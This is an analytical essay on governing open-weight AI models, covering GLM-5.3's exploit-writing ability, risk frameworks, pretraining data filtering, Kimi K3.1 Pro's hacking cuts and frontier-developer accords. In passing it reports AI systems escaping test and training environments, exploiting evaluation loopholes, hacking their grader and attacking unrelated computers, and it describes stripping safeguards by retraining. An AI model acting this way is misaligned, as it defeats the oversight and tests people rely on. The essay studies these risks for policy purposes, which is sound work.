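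Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted models, so evidence that open weights are dangerous suits its business. In the blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn mentions this financial motive but thinks Anthropic is right. Results from testers with other interests mostly agree with Anthropic's. Z.ai itself reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and up to 78.0% for closed American models. These scores are much higher than the 12% for complete exploits because they give credit for partial progress. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, match those NIST published.

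Later tests by others gave similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with a closed model from April, but the best closed models had improved by then.

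### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied on 6 October in "The cyber risk discourse is broken". More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert added that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He thought that people who warned of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models had made a testable prediction that was likely to fail.

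The lack of known attacks is good evidence against a disaster, because people would have noticed one. It is weaker evidence against a moderate rise in attacks, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. If the public could trace 5% of serious attacks to the model used, the chance of tracing none of *N* attacks would be 0.95ᴺ, which is 36% for 20 attacks and 0.6% for 100. A month without a known case would therefore make 100 serious attacks very unlikely, but it would not rule out 20.

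Lambert also observes, as Blanco does, that public reports of AI-assisted attacks mostly involve closed models. This may be partly because the provider of a hosted model can see and report abuse, while nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

His claim about April is harder to support. By the time Z.ai published its weights, selected defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for over four months and had found, according to Fasano and colleagues, more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. So the calm in September does not show that an open release in April would have been equally calm.

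Lambert partly revised his view on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after so many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that people were calling the month "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also described a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since they may help attackers but also tell defenders what to repair.

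Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its annual review in early November. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. Recent state-backed attackers had mostly exploited known vulnerabilities instead of using AI to run whole attacks. This supports Lambert, but GLM-5.3's weights had been available for at most about two months of the year under review. A cheap model could help attackers most with known vulnerabilities. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, an exploit for one publicly listed flaw cost $20.40.

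### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

Lambert and Anthropic disagree partly about how much marginal risk GLM-5.3 added. Marginal risk depends heavily on what people assume would have happened without the release, and it can be negative because a release also helps defenders. GLM-5.3 added a lot compared with the open-weight models available in July. Kimi K3, the best of them, never reached the final stage of an exploit in NIST's 41 samples. GLM-5.3 added no new ability compared with the best closed models, but people could use it without a provider watching.

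This second difference may matter more than a model's rank in the tests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about attackers using open weights to find unknown flaws in private and run long frauds with little human supervision. A weaker model that criminals can run unobserved could add more risk than a stronger one available only through a monitored service.

One can also compare a release with what other open-weight developers would have published a few months later. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.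 On longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model almost seven months older.

The institute warned that this might not predict how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. Just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench, a lag at the short end of the range. One benchmark result does not establish the lag for every kind of attack, but it suggests that defenders have months rather than years to prepare.

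If a release adds harm *h* per month until another open model would have offered the same ability, *L* months later, its marginal harm is

h × L.

With *h* at 10 and *L* at 4, the total is 40. The copies last forever, but they may make a difference only for a limited time. This weakens the earlier argument that an irreversible release causes endless harm. However, it also lets each developer excuse publishing on the grounds that a rival soon would. If all of them publish for this reason, they cause the rival releases they expected.

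### Hosting platforms and hardware

Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, so this is not a count of people, but it does show that a lot of use passes through one website. The platform could add warnings, require users to identify themselves, or delete the model. These measures would affect people who want a convenient and trustworthy source, including most businesses, but not existing copies or anyone willing to get the files elsewhere. The model has 753 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they would take about 17 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Cheaper storage and faster connections make private copying easier.

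Running the model is harder than copying it because the weights normally have to fit in the memory of specialized processors. The table shows how many processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each are needed just to hold the weights, though actual use requires more.

| Storage per parameter | GLM-5.3 (753 billion) | GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 1,506 GB, at least 19 processors | 640 GB, at least 8 |
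| 1 byte | 753 GB, at least 10 | 320 GB, at least 4 |
| Half a byte | 377 GB, at least 5 | 160 GB, at least 2 |

According to 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert had earlier made the general point that weights are not enough without the computing power and tools to use them. Hardware stops most individuals from running GLM-5.3 at home, but not a state agency or a rich criminal group. Hugging Face already lists 37 compressed versions, which store the model's weights less precisely and usually lose some accuracy. If the memory needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall from 377 gigabytes to the 24 of a good gaming card in about four years, or in about two if it halved every six months.

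Running costs also limit how often an attacker can try. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 11, 21 or 840 attempts respectively. DeepSeek's model got less far on this test, but an attacker can repeat a cheap attempt that usually fails, so this limit weakens as prices fall.

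### Cloud providers

People who don't own enough processors can rent machines from a cloud provider or send their requests to a company that runs GLM-5.3 for them. A company that runs the model has most of the powers Z.ai gave up, but only over its own customers. A cloud provider that only rents out machines usually sees much less of what customers do, but it knows who pays and can act on a complaint.

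Some of Ostrom's principles apply again here. The large cloud providers are few and know one another, and their customers have a continuing need for their services. Although nobody controls the published weights, the providers could agree on graduated sanctions that end with all of them closing an abuser's account.

But an abuser needs only one careless provider. If 20 companies host the model and each has an independent 10% chance of failing to screen its customers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Providers in other countries may not join, and criminals can use stolen accounts. Strict monitoring also takes away the privacy that leads many honest users to choose open weights. As running costs fall, more people can run the model themselves, and small companies with few resources for screening can start hosting it.

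### Tracing and the law

Tracing helps mainly with public derivatives. Besides the compressed versions, Hugging Face lists three models that developers made by training GLM-5.3 further. The platform can contact these developers, warn users or remove a dangerous version. If a developer hides a model's origin, an investigator who has its weights can often identify it by comparing them with the original's, because light retraining changes most of the numbers only slightly. This does not work for derivatives that stay private, or for a new model trained only on GLM-5.3's answers, whose weights need not resemble the original's. Tracing a model's origin also does not reveal which model wrote the code in an attack. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to make derivatives and alter them more thoroughly.

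Laws against harmful acts don't depend on tracing copies. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whatever software the attacker used, and prosecutors don't have to show that a licence was binding or that anyone owned the weights. But authorities can enforce these laws only against people and companies they can identify, in countries willing to prosecute rather than protect them, and they usually act after the harm is done.

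Falling costs weaken the law by increasing the number of offenders. If the police can solve *K* of *N* similar offences a year and the penalty is *F*, the average offender faces an expected penalty of

(K / N) × F.

Suppose the police can solve 1,000 cases. If offences rise from 10,000 to 100,000, the chance of punishment falls from 10% to 1%. The penalty would have to be ten times as severe to deter people equally well, unless AI also helps the police solve more cases.

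### How much control remains

These points of influence still reach most users, so it is wrong to say that a released model "cannot be governed at all", although that is closer to the truth for the most dangerous users. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, 900 of them casual and 100 determined. Three barriers, such as a platform, a cloud provider and the law, each stop half of the casual misusers who reach it but only 5% of the determined ones. About 112 casual and 86 determined misusers remain, so the barriers have stopped about 80% of the total.

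If a determined misuser does 100 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only 20%, from 10,900 units to about 8,690. The figures are invented, but they show why the same barriers can look effective to a platform that counts abusive accounts and nearly useless to someone worried about the worst attack.

The barriers are still worth having, particularly for fraud and harassment, where many casual offenders cause much of the harm. A commons institution could still maintain them after publication, because platforms and cloud providers can join it, follow its rules and lose something if it excludes them. But it would control access only to their services, not to the model, and its influence would shrink as people needed those services less. Z.ai later co-wrote a framework for checks before publication, when a developer can still withhold the weights.

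## Rules and limits set before publication: Z.ai's framework and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, published their framework in November 2026, two to three months after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. The framework describes checks for a developer to carry out before deciding whether to publish a model. In October, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the published model would have less hacking skill for anyone to misuse. Neither precaution depends on controlling copies after release, which BigScience's licence failed to do.

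### Why published models need a lower limit

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only the few open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier. It adapts a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework defines red lines, which are outcomes no developer should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and mass manipulation. But many of its protections assume that the developer can monitor users, restrict access or withdraw a release. Tse and colleagues go through the risk management process stage by stage and replace the protections that would stop working once a model is published.

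They judge a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment: where people use the model, and under what rules | The provider sets the conditions and can see much of the use. | Anyone may build the model into anything, from a hobby project to a hospital system. |
| Threat source: who or what could cause harm | The provider can limit or close accounts. | Everyone gets the weights at once, including criminals and hostile states. |
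| Enabling capability: the abilities that make harm possible | What counts is the model as the provider runs it, with its safeguards. | What counts is the most that a skilled attacker can get out of the weights by retraining them. |
| Societal resilience: how well a society withstands harm and recovers from it | Defenders depend on the provider for access. | Defenders can adapt the model and run it themselves. |

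The framework divides possible misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organizations with as much expertise and computing power as a model developer. Once the weights are public, the stronger groups can help the weaker ones. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the altered model for everybody, including ordinary users who may be unable to remove the safeguards themselves.

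A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment and give no formula, but a simple one shows why the limit is lower for published weights. Let *C* be the harm that a model's abilities would cause if nothing stopped misuse, *b* the share of misuse that somebody blocks, and *R* the harm that society can absorb. The release is acceptable if

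C × (1 − b) ≤ R.

Suppose *R* is 10. A provider that blocks 80% of misuse can host a model with a *C* of up to 50. If nobody blocks the misuse of downloaded copies, *b* is zero and the limit for publication is 10. If attackers can also raise *C* by a quarter through retraining, that limit falls to 8. A model with a *C* of 30 would then be within the limit for hosting but far above the limit for publication.

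On the fourth dimension, Tse and colleagues write that a model may fall above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. This is hard to apply because published weights reach every society, and the framework doesn't specify which one to use. A developer that sets *R* by a rich country's defences exposes poorer countries to more than they can absorb, while one that sets it by the weakest country's defences might never publish a capable model.

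### Three zones and one invented model

The evaluation places each model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. The developer may then publish it with proper documentation and should watch for reports of harm. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts or stages the release. It might host the model while considering whether to publish it, or give vetted researchers and auditors access first. Tse and colleagues give the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, only platforms, defenders and others outside the company can still reduce the harm.

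Publication changes the yellow zone most. A company can keep a hosted model in that zone for years because it can monitor requests and close accounts. After publication, the main protection left is the model's safety training, which is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid it, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Retraining for an innocent purpose may also weaken it.

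Suppose a company wants to publish a new coding model and is mainly concerned about hacking. (All the numbers here are invented.) With the safeguards on, the model completes 5% of the attacks in the company's test. Staff then retrain a copy to remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and the copy completes 50%. The company has to use the second figure. The best hosted models from other companies complete 60%, but the best open-weight model completes only 30%, so publication would give unmonitored users a large new ability.

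The company also considers who could use the model. It is too big for a home computer, but a professional team could compress it and post a smaller version. Security firms have had a comparable hosted model for three months, and software makers have fixed half the flaws those firms found. The model crosses no red line, so the company chooses yellow. It hosts the model and gives security firms early access, but does not release the weights.

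Two months later, software makers have repaired 90% of the flaws and another developer has published a model that completes 45%. The company's model has not changed, but the marginal risk of publishing it has fallen, so the company moves it to green. Before publishing, the company trains the model further in programming. Tse and colleagues ask for new tests after any material change in the data, the later training, the tools or the form of release. If the retrained model crosses a red line, the company has to suspend the release. The retesting rule would also have covered GLM-5.3.

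The procedure makes the company look at the right things, but it doesn't determine what the company decides. Another company with the same results might decide that half the flaws was enough and publish in the second week. The move to green also relied on a rival's release. Tse and colleagues recognize that such steps can add up and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but set no limit on it.

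### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The framework lists eight contributors, five from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. This partly fits Ostrom's principle of collective choice, because Z.ai will have to work under the rules and knows how companies build and release models. But unlike a fishing community, Z.ai won't bear most of the harm if the rules are bad. It also benefits commercially from a standard that its last release appears to meet.

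Outsiders had some influence on the framework. The contributors discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai, and several researchers commented on the text, including Stephen Casper, lead author of the study of open technical problems. This is a reasonable way to collect expert knowledge, but it gives the people at risk, such as patients in a hospital that someone might attack, no formal say. The framework presents public scrutiny as an advantage of open weights, but most of that scrutiny begins after publication, when an objection can influence only the next model, whereas the islanders of Nantucket gave their views before any of the mice existed.

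The developer carries out most of the checks itself. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for releases that go beyond the best hosted models. They want auditors to have full access to the weights, because an auditor who can only query a model can't test how it would behave after retraining. However, no independent body chooses the auditors or decides what follows from their findings. The monitors would answer to the company, although Stern asked for monitors who answer to the people affected.

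Even an honest developer can misread its test results. According to the framework, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, drew scrutiny in August for escaping a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

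The framework has no penalties for developers that skip its checks, although some governments legally require parts of such a process. It also leaves open who is responsible when somebody alters a published model to do harm. Its zones get stricter with the danger of a model, not the conduct of its developer, so they only slightly resemble graduated sanctions. The main pressure to comply comes from reputation, because journalists and customers can now compare Z.ai's next release with the standard it helped to write.

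### Tiers of access and the advantage of established companies

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would give outsiders more say in the decision. They also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but they ask public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. One body they use as an example is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews whether new chemistry could affect compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

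Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common thresholds with two releases from 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They concede that a general score doesn't show that R1 contained as much information about weapons. Still, a company that holds back a model for safety achieves little if another company publishes an equally dangerous one.

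Experts won't always agree on the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare a report by the US National Academies with one by RAND, an American research organization. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies studied specialized tools, such as those for designing proteins, and found little cause for alarm. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level. Safety institutes that relied on different reports might therefore put the same model in different tiers.

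Under their proposal, most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers experiment with the model but never receive the weights. The sandbox is much safer because downloaded weights can leak, as LLaMA's did. Tse and colleagues also include controlled downloads among their options for the yellow zone, and these carry the same risk of leaks.

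Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. One objection is that such precaution entrenches the companies already in the lead. Under the formula above, a company could sell access to a hosted model rated 50, while a competitor could publish a model rated no higher than 8. The competitor could host its model too, but it would need data centres and staff to monitor users, and universities would lose a model they could study and adapt. Tse and colleagues themselves count more competition and lower barriers to entry among the benefits of open weights.

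Testing costs add to larger companies' advantage. If a full evaluation costs $2 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million.

Some of this is avoidable. Tse and colleagues apply the heaviest checks only at the frontier and ask for simplified tests of models well below it, so the checks would barely affect a small developer with an ordinary model. Public institutes could pay for the more expensive tests. Judging releases by marginal risk even favours companies that are catching up, because the first model released with a given ability faces the strictest review and later ones face less.

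The objection is much stronger against permanent closure than against a delay. If defenders need four months to repair the flaws a new model can find, a four-month delay puts competitors at some disadvantage but still lets them publish. The danger is that nobody ends the delay. Companies that sell hosted models would have a reason to keep finding new risks, so they should not control the body that decides when it ends. Özcan and colleagues also worry about the opposite unfairness, in which European regulators examine hosted models rigorously while equally capable open-weight models get through with minimal oversight.

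### Knowledge that a model never learns

Both proposals try to control who gets a dangerous ability. A developer can also try to produce a model that lacks it. Developers usually add safeguards late, by training a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, which is why so little retraining brings it back. When Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, attacked GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, it got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts. Methods for making a trained model forget have done little better. Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid them.

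O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore removed the knowledge, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons, from the text before training the model on it. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored roughly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

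The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full text and some on the filtered text, and gave them a public test of biological knowledge. The test was flawed because a model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the choices side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of language, common sense and other subjects.

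The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled the best of the safeguards that developers add after training.

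This is a large improvement, but the attack was still small. The models were first trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attacker used, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good material to be harder. The public collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and real instructions for weapons should be harder to assemble. A state could do it, and a well-funded group might, but the cost would deter many others.

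A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies to it. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered ones. An attacker could do the same with a search tool or a folder of scientific papers. The researchers note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That is a fair point when the paper contains the whole answer, but less so when the difficulty lies in combining many papers. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made the filtered models resist this attack, but it failed when the attacker combined retraining with supplied text.

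An attempt to go further by teaching the models false biology didn't work. It sometimes raised their scores, perhaps because the invented text made them more familiar with the subject.

The models in the study were small and could not hold a conversation, and answering multiple-choice questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive. Hacking may therefore be difficult to address by filtering. It depends partly on specific facts about software flaws and partly on a thorough understanding of how programs work, which every good coding model needs.

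### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing its weights. It offered the model as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights in November. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

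The company also trained a version without the cuts, and comparing the two gives a rare direct measurement of what such a limit achieves in a frontier model. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws. The odds in the last column are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task |
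|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points over K3. With them it rose by 47.7, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase. This slightly understates their effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The model failed twice as many tasks with the cuts as without them, and its odds of success fell by more than half. The cuts removed about 140 points, or a little over a quarter, from a possible gain of about 510 on the scale NIST uses for such comparisons, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of success.

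Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, 14 weeks earlier. If the company's models kept improving at the same rate, they would make up the difference in about four weeks. An attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two with the released model would succeed 96% of the time, more often than a single attempt with the uncut version. But the model may fail the same task for the same reason every time, so a second attempt should help less than this.

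One reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot made the cuts after K3 had already been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. The new model therefore started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models were never trained on the material. The other reason is probably that hacking requires much of the same knowledge as programming, which K3.1 Pro does well. It solved 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

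AISI, the British institute that had measured in July how far open-weight models lagged, tested K3.1 Pro's hacking on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a hosted Anthropic model from June, on three new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. In July, British and American government testers had found K3 well below the leading models. Of the open-weight models AISI had tested, K3.1 Pro was the best at hacking, even though its developer had deliberately limited its hacking.

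Moonshot's figures are also for the model as it was released. Under Z.ai's framework, the relevant score would be that of a copy retrained on hacking exercises. The difference between 81% and 90.5% came from the developer leaving out such material, and an attacker with enough computing power could retrain the model on some of it. Retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive, which limits this to well-equipped groups for now.

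### Whether built-in limits can replace sanctions

A limit built in during training is part of every copy of the model, including stolen or anonymous ones. Unlike a penalty or a licence such as BLOOM's, it works without anyone watching the user, noticing a breach or going to court.

But the limit acts on users. Developers can decide not to build it in, so sanctions are needed for them too. An attacker who wants the best open-weight model for hacking will choose the one with the fewest limits. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's model solved 85.7% of the tasks, so Moonshot's restraint lowered the best score available to attackers from 90.5% to 85.7%. That is a drop of 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up. If DeepSeek had already published a model that solved 91%, Moonshot's restraint would not have lowered the best available score at all, which is another example of the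 unilateralist's curse.

Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier has a related weakness, because the limit rises whenever others release a more capable model. A fixed ceiling, such as a rule against publishing any model that can take over a company's network by itself, would not rise with their releases.

Built-in limits could still make sanctions more effective. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their computing power to filter biology text and found no measurable loss of general ability, and Moonshot kept nearly all of its model's usefulness for programming. When developers lose this little by complying, even a mild penalty may be enough. They would lose more under rules against hacking skills that were strict enough to matter, since those rules would begin to damage ordinary programming.

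Someone would also have to check that developers follow the rules. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents its developer left out, and most developers keep their training data secret. An inspector could instead retrain a copy of the model before publication and measure what it can do. Checking a small number of known companies at a known time would be much easier than monitoring millions of users afterwards.

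Limiting a model's ability to find software flaws also makes it less useful to defenders. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A developer could reduce the loss to defenders by hosting the unrestricted version for vetted security teams and publishing only the limited one. Researchers have also begun to train models that keep a dangerous ability in a separate module, which the developer can leave out of the published weights, though Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale so far. Neither arrangement would affect DeepSeek, and Moonshot cannot make a competitor accept the limits it chose for itself.

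## Limits agreed among frontier AI developers

Moonshot could not make a competitor accept the limits it chose, but an agreement among developers might. The few companies able to train a frontier model know one another, hire one another's staff and expect to compete for years. They resemble fishers who share a harbour more closely than the strangers who download a model do. An agreement would also take effect before a model is trained, and so before anyone could publish or steal it. In the autumn of 2026, several leading American companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and two of them began to discuss limits on how capable their models may become.

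### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

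He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, people from independent organizations who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

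Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much that research would reduce the risk.

### What the White House accord requires

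On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control.

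| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
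| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and see that problems are fixed |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and good practice. The accord says that laws may eventually make sense but creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures. It reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

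None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or sets a condition for publishing its weights. Signatories promise to look for dangers and deal with those they find, but each still decides for itself how much danger is too much. The regular meetings may matter more in the long run, because a group that meets repeatedly could agree on a shared limit on acceptable danger.

### Perplexity as a common measure

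Companies need something to measure before they can agree on a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, better prediction is the best sign of progress.

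Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives the next three words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its average loss and its perplexity are

loss = −[ln(1/2) + ln(1/4) + ln(1/8)] / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4.

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, though in practice the units are word fragments. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns from text.

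In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer may pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

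Altman and Brockman write that caution has already set OpenAI back. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. They want shared rules so that a company that pauses doesn't fall behind. But they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

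A limit that rises as safeguards improve fits Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit the conditions. The other half of the idea is a limit relative to people, and perplexity is a rather poor measure for that. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that people predict text worse than even quite small models do. By this measure, AI passed human level years before it could do most office work. A perplexity limit would have to be set relative to earlier models, and somebody would have to judge separately how those models compare with people.

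### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of common measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

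| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to build a model with a loss below 0.90, the rule would have forbidden GPT-4.5, which scores 137 on Anthropic's own capability index, and permitted o3, which scores 149. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. These are only a few models and not a random sample, and the index is the work of one developer. Still, a loss limit that would stop the weaker of two models and allow the stronger needs to be combined with at least one other measure.

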